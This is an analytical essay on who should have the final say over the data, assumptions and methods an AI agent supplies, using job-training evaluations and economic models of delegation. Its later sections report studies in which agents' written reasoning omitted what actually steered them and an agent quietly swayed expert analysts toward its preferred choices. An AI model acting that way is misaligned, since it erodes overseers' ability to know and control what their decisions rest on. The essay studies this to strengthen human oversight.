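# Human authority over the information, assumptions and methods an AI system supplies

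## Information, assumptions and methods in AI-assisted work

When an AI system does part of an analysis, it supplies facts, makes assumptions where facts are missing, and chooses a method for reaching a conclusion. Human authority over this work means that people decide which facts, assumptions and methods the result may rest on. However, the person who signs the result may never have seen most of them.

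In a hypothetical case, a regional labour agency wants to know whether a job-training programme it has run raised participants' earnings. An official asks an agent, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code (a definition that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses in its research). Within the hour, the agent returns a twelve-page report stating at the top that training raised earnings by $1,000 a year. The official reads the report, finds nothing odd and signs it.

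This is close to what people already do. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research and 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Serafin Grundl gave agents and human economists the same questions about cause and effect, and the two groups reached similar median estimates, according to the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2026. However, estimates from separate runs of the same model varied widely. A competent economist could well reach the official's figure of $1,000, but a second run might have produced a different one.

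### One number, taken apart

Information here means the factual claims, data and sources that the system brings in. The agent took participants' pay from a follow-up survey and cited two earlier evaluations as evidence that gains of this size are normal. It could have used official earnings records instead of the survey. The choice between these sources affected the results of the National JTPA Study, an experiment of the late 1980s that randomly assigned 20,601 applicants to services under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) or to a control group. Heckman and Smith (2000) reanalysed its results for young people in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*. The programme reduced young men's earnings over the first twelve months by an estimated $555 based on their own reports of their pay, but by $240, too little to distinguish from zero, based on state unemployment-insurance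 records for the same men.

Results can also depend on who has usable records. In an older experiment, the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports a gain of $1,794 when only men whose 1974 earnings are known are included. Men in that subset had been out of work more, which may explain some of the difference.

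An assumption is something the work relies on without establishing it, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose 1,000 people enrolled in the agency's programme and 400 left early. The following year, those who finished earned $21,000 on average, those who left earned $17,000, and a comparison group who never enrolled earned $20,000. The agent dropped the leavers from its data and compared $21,000 with $20,000, which produced the $1,000 gain in the report. With the leavers included, participants averaged $19,400, so the programme appears to have lowered earnings by $600. Dropping the leavers does no harm if they resemble the people who stayed. If they left because they were already struggling, the agent has compared the more successful trainees with an unselected group of outsiders. Nobody can tell from the enrolment files alone which was the case.

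The JTPA evaluators faced a version of this, because around 40 percent of the people assigned to training never enrolled. Counting everyone assigned, they estimated the effect on young men at -$854 over 18 months. They then divided by the share who enrolled to estimate the effect on enrollees, which came to -$1,356. That step assumes that the no-shows fared exactly as they would have in the control group. But about half of the no-shows had received some service, mostly counselling or help with a job search, and Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, point out that such partial treatment typically breaks the assumption. Trying reasonable alternative assumptions showed that they changed the estimate only modestly in this case.

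The method is the procedure that turns information and assumptions into a conclusion, including the choice of what to measure and compare. The agency's agent had to choose an outcome, a comparison group and a statistical model. It chose annual pay as the outcome, though it could have chosen employment or arrests. Heckman and Smith note that in some earlier evaluations, such as that of the US Job Corps, much of the measured benefit came from effects on things like crime.

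Robert LaLonde's 1986 study is the classic demonstration of how the choice of comparison group and model can change a result. He took the trainees from the National Supported Work experiment, which had already measured the effect of training, and tried to recover that effect using men from ordinary surveys as the comparison group. Imbens and Xu reprint his figures. Comparing the trainees' 1978 earnings with those of men in one large household survey suggests that training lowered their earnings by $15,578. But the survey men were earning about $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000, so most of that gap predates the training. Comparing how much each group's earnings grew between 1975 and 1978 gives a gain from training of $425 for the same two groups. The same growth comparison with men from a different survey gives a gain of $1,714.

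An expert would reject the first of those figures immediately, but would find it harder to choose between the other two without the experiment. Even an experiment leaves much unsettled. Heckman and Smith say it is false that experiments produce "one number". Two official reports on the JTPA study covered the same 18 months, but for young men recommended for miscellaneous services, the estimated effect on earnings changed from -$1,976 in the earlier report to +$249 in the later one. The evaluators had changed how they constructed earnings and had left out young men with an arrest record. Congress had responded to the early estimates by cutting the programme's youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

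Information, assumptions and methods overlap. Dropping the leavers is a step in a method, but an assumption makes that step acceptable. The three are still worth distinguishing because a reviewer has to handle them differently. A reviewer can look up a pay record, but not what the leavers would have earned had they stayed.

### The final say, and who really has it

The final say is the right to accept, change or reject a contribution before anyone relies on it. The official formally has the final say over everything in the report, but never knew that there was a choice between survey and official records, or that 400 people were missing from the data.

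The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a subordinate knows much more than a superior, the subordinate can have real authority without formal authority. The superior can always reverse a proposal they have not studied, but they would be choosing blindly, so they usually do better to approve it. Overload has the same effect, because a superior with too many decisions to make has little time to learn about each one.

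In Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of firms, the superior loses out because the subordinate prefers a different project. People can lose control to an AI system in the same way even if the system has no preferences, as long as it consistently favours one measure. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data and found such tendencies, which differed between model families.

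An official who knows nothing about evaluation can reasonably approve the agent's work without scrutinizing it, since overriding it on a hunch would probably make the report worse. But approving a conclusion is different from controlling what went into it. In a 2026 column written with his son for Hong Kong's *The Standard*, retired chief executive Frank Ng compares the reviewer to a chef asked to approve a finished dish, who can judge its taste without detecting a substituted ingredient.

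In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state and told them to analyse it rigorously. The instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and picked one to report. Agents given the favourable paragraph tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and agents given the hostile one tended to report the opposite. Experts then reviewed summaries of 40 reported analyses, drawn from this question and three others, and most of the experts on each panel found no major error in 31 of them. They may well have been right about each analysis on its own, but a reviewer who sees only the reported model has no say over the 99 that the agent left out.

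A correct-looking answer is poor evidence that the assumptions and methods behind it are sound. With one widely used comparison sample, several modern methods give estimates close to the experimental gain of $1,794 from the National Supported Work data, so anyone judging by results would approve them. Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training, when the true effect had to be zero. All of the methods produced large negative estimates. There is therefore little support for the assumption that trainees and comparison men were alike after adjustment for recorded traits, and the agreement with the experiment may owe a lot to luck. The labour agency does not even have an experimental result for comparison.

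Signing the report doesn't settle who should decide about each fact, assumption and method that an AI system supplies. Nor does it settle what makes the decision that person's own, so that they could have chosen otherwise and would have known why.

### Why checking is hard

People find it hard to check what an AI system supplies partly because there is so much of it. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), summarised by the Italian trade site Assodigitale, Anthropic examined more than 400,000 conversations with its agent Claude Code. A request from someone who knew the subject led to an average of ten actions and about 3,200 words of output. Anthropic sums up the division of labour as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how, so choices of method pass to the agent more or less by default. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) also observe in *AI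 as Part of Self* that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. A person who did these steps separately had more occasions to stop and check.

People able to check an agent's work are expensive. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 40 runs cost under $70. Checking 40 runs took 120 separate judgements by reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, who agreed with one another only loosely. Subject knowledge clearly helps, since in Anthropic's data experts' requests succeeded 65 percent of the time and novices' 39 percent. But if an expert has to check everything, the agency loses much of what it saved by using an agent.

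People are tempted to skim an AI system's output, and skimming can become overreliance, which means accepting the output when it is wrong or when their own judgement was better. Skill does not reliably prevent this. The Transmitter reports that when fifty professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers with the aid. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, professional analysts mostly agreed with the agent on choices with two defensible answers.

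Even a patient expert can examine only the choices that are visible, and many are never written down. Human work has long had this problem. Gao and Xiao had agents map the analytical choices behind ten published papers, and the choices most able to overturn a paper's conclusion were largely ones its text did not mention. Such choices can be very simple. When the 150 agents estimated how trading volume had changed over the years, whether an agent counted dollars or shares accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their answers. A standard checklist catches only some of these choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping the choices agents make, reports that Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from agents' analyses using a fixed scheme. About a third did not fit the scheme, and in one example a choice it had missed shifted the conclusion.

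The official could ask the agent why it did what it did. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the text that serves as their working before they give an answer. Ng objects that the explanation is "another generated output", which may describe a plausible route to the result without recording the route the agent took. His objection is slightly too strong for agents that work in code, because the official can rerun the code and get $1,000 again. Rerunning it establishes what the agent computed, but not why it computed that instead of something else. The written account can mislead about the reason, and researchers have since tested this directly.

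Miao and colleagues quote the working of two AI agents that had found nearly the same thing, a slight tendency for support for welfare to be lower where there was more immigration. One agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The other attributed it to differences between countries and went on to adjust for them. Either note would satisfy most readers, but neither agent mentioned the paragraph about immigration it had been given at the start, which was the only thing the researchers had varied.

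## Deciding who has the final say

Several people could have stopped the labour agency's agent from dropping the 400 trainees who left early. The official could have done so after looking more closely at the data. So could the head of the agency, who ordered the evaluation and will use it to decide whether the programme continues. A professional association of evaluators could have required analysts to count everyone who enrols. The trainees know why they left, and they could lose the programme if the report is wrong on this point.

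The company that developed the agent is a less obvious candidate. When the official's request leaves something unspecified, the agent relies on habits from its training, so the developer shapes the outcome without knowing that the agency exists. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers formally approve the decisions. The AI system is also a candidate, because the agency might reasonably let its answers stand if it settles some kinds of question better than the official does.

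Much of the disagreement is about whether the final say should go to whoever must answer for the result or to whoever is most likely to get it right.

### The people who must answer for the result

An official who signs a misleading report has to explain it, correct it and perhaps resign over it. Nobody can demand any of that from an AI agent, which is one reason to leave the final say with people. Mizrahi (2025) goes further in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, arguing that a language model cannot be an epistemic authority (roughly, a source whose better grasp of a subject gives others reason to believe it) if nobody can hold it accountable. According to *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025), researchers who outsource part of their thinking remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility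 with the system's designers.

Mizrahi's step from accountability to belief is doubtful. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable, but a nurse has good reason to trust it over the feel of a patient's forehead. Accountability is a better reason to let the nurse decide what to do about the reading.

A more practical objection is that the accountable person may be unable to do the job. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them, so the policies help governments justify using faulty algorithms. Green would make institutions, more than individual overseers, the main safeguard. Kandikatla and Radeljić also report a warning from medicine about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients are blamed for failures that began in an opaque system. The official who signed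 the twelve-page report is in much the same position. Green's objection is a reason not to stop at naming a responsible person. An agency could also give that person the time, the records and the standing to refuse.

People may also need to keep making decisions to stay able to make them. In *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026) want humans to remain the "evaluative authority" over what AI produces. They worry about epistemic agency, the capacity to start, monitor, check and take responsibility for how one produces knowledge. They cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it but left them doing worse on their own afterwards. Among participants with AI access, the 61 percent who mainly asked for solutions declined relative to their earlier test, while the 27 percent who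 asked for hints and clarification improved. The two groups had started level, but participants chose how to use the tool, so motivation could account for some of the difference. If the effect is real, an organisation that lets an AI agent decide everything may later have nobody able to take the decisions back.

### Reliability and stakes

The rival position gives authority to whoever does the task best and adds human control as mistakes become more serious. Kapusta (2025), in *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology*, argues that authority should depend on expertise, the severity of the consequences and the values involved, and expresses the human share as a number between 0 and 1. Ethical decisions get about 0.9, medical diagnosis 0.6, financial analysis 0.3 and data processing 0.1. Kapusta chose these numbers arbitrarily, and it is hard to say what 0.3 of a decision would be when the official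 can only accept or reject the comparison that excludes the leavers.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a scheme that is easier to apply, in which a task's risk determines how closely people must be involved and its complexity determines how the AI system helps. The system can handle simple, low-risk tasks alone. In complex, high-risk work, people lead and the system criticises their reasoning. But greater risk does not always call for the same change in the system's role. They cite a healthcare study by Dai and Singh in which AI worked best as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion, after a specialist, for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI.

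An AI system's authority could also change with its track record. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continuously adjusts how much an organisation delegates to an AI model. The policy uses Bayesian learning, which revises an estimate as each new piece of evidence arrives. In a simple version, the agency starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. It checks 20 of the agent's answers and finds 18 correct, so it estimates a 19/22, or 86 percent, chance that the next answer will be right. The official could stop checking every answer once this estimate rose above an agreed level, and would start again after a run of failures.

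This only works for answers that somebody can check. The official can check 20 pay figures against state records, but not the assumption about the leavers, so an agent can build a good record on information while its assumptions remain untested. The agency also couldn't use any success rate to decide whether to count fewer arrests as a benefit of job training.

### Deferring to an AI system

Some philosophers think an AI system can itself be an epistemic authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) draws on Rico Hauswald, who argued for this possibility the same year. Lange favours an account on which an authority must be in a much better position than the user to know about the subject, and able to help the user learn about it, but does not need beliefs of its own. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this, arguing that high predictive accuracy does not amount to genuine expertise.

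Philosophers disagree about what users should do with their own reasons when a system does qualify as an authority. Preemptionists hold that the authority's verdict should replace those reasons. Their main argument is based on track records. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the system is right 79 percent of the time (0.27 out of 0.34). A person who knows nothing else about the question will therefore be right less often if they side with themselves in these cases.

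Lange thinks this goes wrong in practice. Users who have watched a system succeed tend to assume that it has already taken account of what they know. They may also fail to notice its mistakes, because AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can signal a human expert's error. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any reasons of her own to build on. The point about hesitation applies somewhat less now, since many models produce written reasoning that includes expressions of doubt, though a user can't be sure that this text reflects how the model reached its answer.

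Lange would have the user treat the output as one weighty reason alongside their own. The user still defers by default, but holds back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The last condition could easily apply at the labour agency. Suppose the official remembers that a bus route closed halfway through the course and that most of the leavers had no car. The enrolment files don't mention the bus, so the agent could not have taken it into account.

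In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. A preemptionist can reply that the feeling of having spotted something the system missed is also fallible. If people who act on that feeling are wrong more often than right, they would do better to ignore it. Finding out whether they are takes evidence, and the answer will vary by kind of item.

Both views are about what to believe. The official could believe the agent's estimate and still keep the right to decide whether the agency relies on it.

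### What keeping control is worth

Aghion and Tirole's model of firms can be used to calculate the value of having the final say. A superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The superior gains B from the project that is best for them and, on average, αB from the subordinate's favourite, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. At least one project is so bad that neither would pick one at random.

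Suppose the superior keeps the right to decide. With probability E the superior is informed and takes B. With probability (1 − E)e only the subordinate is informed, and the superior approves the subordinate's favourite. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The superior can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the superior hands over the right to decide, an informed subordinate simply chooses their favourite. An uninformed one accepts the superior's suggestion, if there is one. The superior can then expect

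eαB + (1 − e)EB.

In the labour agency, the official is the superior, the AI agent is the subordinate and the projects are possible analyses. Suppose the official understands the options 20 percent of the time and the agent 90 percent, and the agent's choice gives the official 80 percent of the best payoff, B. Keeping control is then worth 0.776B to the official, and delegating is worth 0.74B. But an official who keeps control still adopts the agent's proposal in 72 percent of cases.

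Subtracting one expression from the other leaves eE(1 − α)B, which here is 0.036B. The right to overrule has value only when both parties are informed and want different things. Its value is never negative, so on these terms the superior should always keep it. Firms delegate anyway because a subordinate whose boss may overrule them has less reason to investigate, and because people may accept lower pay for a job that gives them more freedom. Neither reason obviously applies to an AI agent. The official can get a more thorough search by paying for a longer run, and the agent does not have to be persuaded to take the job.

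The agency can therefore keep the formal right to decide at very little cost, but it has to spend money to know enough to use that right. The model also predicts that people will invest less in that knowledge as AI improves. In the example, each extra percentage point on E is worth 0.28 percent of B to the official, but only 0.06 percent if e rises to 0.99 and α to 0.95. A perfectly conscientious official would then spend less time studying the options, and the agent would decide even more of the cases.

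Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm overloads its managers, because a boss with no time to interfere gives subordinates a reason to show initiative. That benefit largely disappears with AI agents, so overloading the people who oversee them is mostly harmful. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors.

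The model fits AI badly in other ways. An uninformed subordinate in the model admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas an AI agent may make a proposal even when it has learned nothing. Suppose the agent always makes a proposal, and adopting an uninformed one loses B. With the same numbers as before, keeping control is worth 0.696B and delegating 0.62B, so the advantage of control roughly doubles. A firm can also bring a subordinate's interests closer to its own through hiring, training and career prospects. An agency that rents an AI system can write better instructions, but the developer has usually made the other choices that shape the system's behaviour.

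### When an override helps

The model departs most seriously from practice in assuming that an informed superior never makes a mistake. Real reviewers reject good answers as well as bad ones, and a simple calculation shows when their reviews do more good than harm.

Let the AI system be right with probability p. Reviewers wrongly override a share f of its right answers, each of which then becomes wrong. They catch a share d of its errors and replace a share c of those with the right answer. After review, the share of right answers is

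p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dc.

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)dc is greater than pf, which means the reviewers must correct more wrong answers than they introduce.

Reviewers who have the final say can lower a system's accuracy even if they rarely override its right answers. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, and its reviewers catch 30 percent of its errors, repair 80 percent of those, and override 5 percent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 start out right, and the reviewers make 45 of them wrong. They catch 30 of the 100 errors and repair 24. That leaves 879 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90 percent to 87.9 percent.

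The same reviewers would improve a system that was right less than about 83 percent of the time. To improve one that was right 90 percent of the time, they would have to override fewer than 2.7 percent of its right answers, and at 99 percent, fewer than 0.25 percent. Reviewers whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the system becomes more accurate.

The calculation gives every error equal weight, but some errors do more harm than others. In the example, review becomes worthwhile if the errors that reviewers fix do about twice as much harm as the ones they introduce. Catching an analysis that would wrongly close a training programme could outweigh many needless corrections to footnotes. Reviewers can also lower f by asking for a second analysis when they are in doubt, instead of substituting their own answer. This takes time, but a right answer then has a chance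 of being kept.

### People and AI together

Researchers call it complementarity when a person with an AI system does better than either alone. The largest body of evidence on it, now dated, is a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined 106 experiments. Afroogh and colleagues report that people working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was slightly larger in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

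Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54. This roughly fits the override condition, since reviewers of a strong system have few errors to fix and many right answers they could make wrong. The experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the averages are a poor guide to current products. But AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so human intervention will worsen results on more tasks unless reviewers have become more selective.

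A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much better than physicians an AI system can be at diagnosis. The system, MAI-DxO, starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right in 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right in 36.1 percent. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. The tests MAI-DxO chose would also have cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests. It was therefore better both at deciding what information to gather and at interpreting it.

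The cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes an earlier version of the work, explains that another AI model held each case file and revealed a finding only when asked. The physicians also worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, and none took part. These conditions probably made the gap larger than it would be in a hospital, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-5 with only a short prompt reached 78.9 percent on the same difficult cases.

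The study did not include a group of physicians reviewing MAI-DxO's diagnoses, so it gives no direct evidence on whether physicians should have the power to overrule it. The override condition suggests that physicians who caught and repaired errors at the rates in the earlier example would have to leave more than 95 percent of the system's correct diagnoses alone. Physicians who found the right diagnosis themselves in about a third of cases might still manage that, since recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions.

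Even when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, that may not justify combining them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can measure this advantage, called complementarity, until the right answers are known, so a decision-maker can't use it to decide whom to trust today. A poor reviewer and a poor system can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. A better average can also hide worse results for one group of people, and a tiny gain may take hours of work. They suggest treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as its stability when the AI system changes.

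### Dividing up the decisions

The agency can do better by assigning the final say item by item than by giving one party the final say over a whole report. It starts by listing the facts, assumptions and choices of method that could change the conclusion. The agent can draft the list, and the official adds to it.

For each item, the official asks whether better information would settle it. Two people who knew everything about the programme could still disagree about whether fewer arrests should count as a success, because they want different things from job training. This is a choice of values, so the head of the agency should make it, within the limits of the law and after hearing from the people affected. The agent and its developer are not entitled to make it, however accurate their record.

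Many items need to be split before anyone can assign them. Dropping the leavers, for example, involves a factual question about why they left and a choice about what to measure. The agency might want to know the effect of offering a place to everyone who enrols, or the effect of completing the course. The official can investigate why people left, perhaps by telephoning some of the 400. The head of the agency should choose which effect to measure, because that depends on what the report is for.

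In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue that a step should stay with people, however capable AI becomes, if people's own judgement sets the standard for doing it well. They call such steps non-delegable. Their example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as interview transcripts into categories. An agent may propose categories, but a person accepts, modifies or rejects each one, and people then discuss the finished set with colleagues or interviewees. The software blocks a separate agent from applying the categories until somebody has recorded that approval. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design on practitioners. Their criterion works well for choices about values, but it is less convincing for another of their examples, assembling the concepts of a field, because a researcher could approve an agent's list without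 judging any of it.

For questions of fact, the override condition is the better guide. If the official can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones and mistakes would be serious, the official should decide. If the agent is far more accurate and the official can't tell which answers are right, the agent's answer should stand unless one of Lange's reasons for holding back applies. Where a mistake would be easy to undo, the agency can use what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without asking and the superior steps in later only if letting the decision stand would do more harm than reversing it. This suits cleaning data files, but not publishing an estimate that a legislature may use to cut a budget.

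For the labour agency, the result might look like this:

| Item | Final say | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merging and cleaning the pay files | The agent, unless the official reverses it | Errors are cheap to find and undo |
| Survey or state earnings records | The official | The official can compare the two sources |
| Why the 400 people left | The official, after asking some of them | The answer isn't in the agent's data |
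| Effect of enrolling or of completing | The head of the agency | It depends on the decision that the report will inform |
| Statistical model | The official, within the profession's standards | Several models may be defensible |
| Whether fewer arrests count as a benefit | The head of the agency, after hearing from trainees | It is a choice of values |

One named person should have the final say on each item. In Aghion and Tirole's model, partners who share the benefits of a project each have less reason to study it, because they can rely on the others. Unless extra effort quickly becomes very burdensome, adding partners leaves the group less informed. Having three people sign the official's report could therefore lead to less checking than having one person sign it. The trainees instead need a right to object before the decision is final. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on work by Dewatripont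 and Tirole, who found that advocates present information selectively, but that competition between them and a chance for the losing side to appeal limit this.

The people named should decide as much as they can before the agent starts. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside examiners who don't get involved until a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. The official was in a similar position when the twelve-page report arrived. Deciding early also prevents anyone from choosing between the effect of enrolling and the effect of completing based on which number they prefer. Some choices will come up only once the agent is working with the data, so its instructions should require it to stop and ask about any that could change the conclusion. The developer, through the defaults it set, has the final say on anything that nobody has listed and the agent doesn't raise.

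## How specialists adopt an AI's choices without noticing

Even if the labour agency gives its official the final say over the statistical model, the official may end up with whichever model the agent recommended. If the agent argued well for it, the official might even remember the choice as their own. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of how often this happens to people who analyse data professionally. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and gave them a job much like the official's.

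### Four choices and a coin

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for farms that want it. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The analysts worked with the agent Claude Code on records of farms that had chosen whether to join. They had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

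*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices the analysts faced, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. The analysts could compare advised farms with the others after adjusting for differences between them, or compare how much each group had changed over time. The estimate could cover every farm in the cooperative or only the enrolled ones, and it could count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

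Choices like these can determine what the board does. Suppose advised farms harvest 5 percent more per hectare but spend 4 percent more to do it. Both measures are correct, but the increase in yield per hectare meets the board's threshold, while the increase in yield per unit of cost is only about 1 percent and falls short.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers did not tell participants about this. They instructed the agent to make the best honest case for its option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. A fifth coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation.

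On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

### What 86 percent agreement implies

Some of that agreement is coincidence. Suppose that a share s of the choices go the agent's way whatever it favours, and that analysts make the rest independently. Because a coin picked the agent's side, the agent will match half of the independent choices by luck. Total agreement is then

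s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.86 gives s = 0.72. Out of every 100 choices, the agent in effect decided 72. The analysts decided the other 28, and 14 of those happened to match the agent's preference. The calculation holds even if the independent choices don't split evenly between the two options. If every independent analyst preferred yield per hectare, half of them would still have matched their agent's preference, because half would have had an agent that favoured it.

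Herdağdelen and colleagues arrive at the same figure directly, finding that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This is a net effect, so if a few analysts deliberately did the opposite of what the agent favoured, the share who followed it must have been more than 72%.

A Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the agreement for each choice. The last column below shows the formula's results for those figures.

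| Choice | Agreement with the agent | Share the agent settled |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84% |
| Weighting of farms | 90% | 80% |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64% |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62% |

Methods of comparison are a central topic in causal inference, so analysts may already have had firmer views about them. But with 50 participants, a gap of ten percentage points is about five people and could be due to chance.

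Many analysts had no settled view for the agent to change, which makes the cases where they did have one especially informative. In some cases an analyst took a side before the agent made its argument. When the agent then favoured the other option, analysts switched 60 percent of the time. When it agreed with them, they switched 6 percent of the time, which is roughly how often people changed their minds anyway. The paper puts the effect at 53 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

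IT之家 reports that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. A trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest protective effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to the board. When it favoured extending the service to all farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured ending the service. With about 25 analysts in each group, the difference is four or five people.

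The statistical evidence for this effect is weak. *Studio Anthropic*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports a p-value of 0.037 from the unadjusted analysis and 0.069 from the main model, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Both figures come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, putting both above 0.05.

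Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 percentage points (p = 0.110), so the result is inconclusive.

By this stage the analysts had an estimate and a bar to compare it with, which left less room to sway them. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. The researchers used only the coin flips for those choices to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this test in advance, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it still suggests that the agent influenced the recommendations mostly by influencing the estimate. A reviewer who only checked the estimate against the bar would have found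 most of the recommendations sensible.

### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards, participants recalled most of their choices accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

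People can leave the agent out of their explanations without being dishonest. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for choosing that measure, and might think it irrelevant who first suggested it. The feeling of ownership is harder to explain this way. Obozrevatel reports that the agent swayed people who considered the result their own about as much as those who said the agent had taken the lead. Confidence did not show how closely someone had followed the agent, either. In a Romanian account, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

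Something similar happens without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price shifted their valuations towards it as strongly as it did the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them. The agents mostly denied it, and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

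An organisation therefore learns little by asking its analysts how much they relied on AI. Turner draws this lesson and sets a more demanding test for his own work. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. The second requirement is the useful one, because the analysts in the trial could explain their choices very well with arguments the agent had given them.

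### How far the result carries

The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may present both options or only slightly prefer one. The 86 percent figure therefore applies to an agent that argues firmly for one side, and everyday influence is probably weaker. The researchers also tested only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a single task in a single profession, and no real farmer stood to lose anything.

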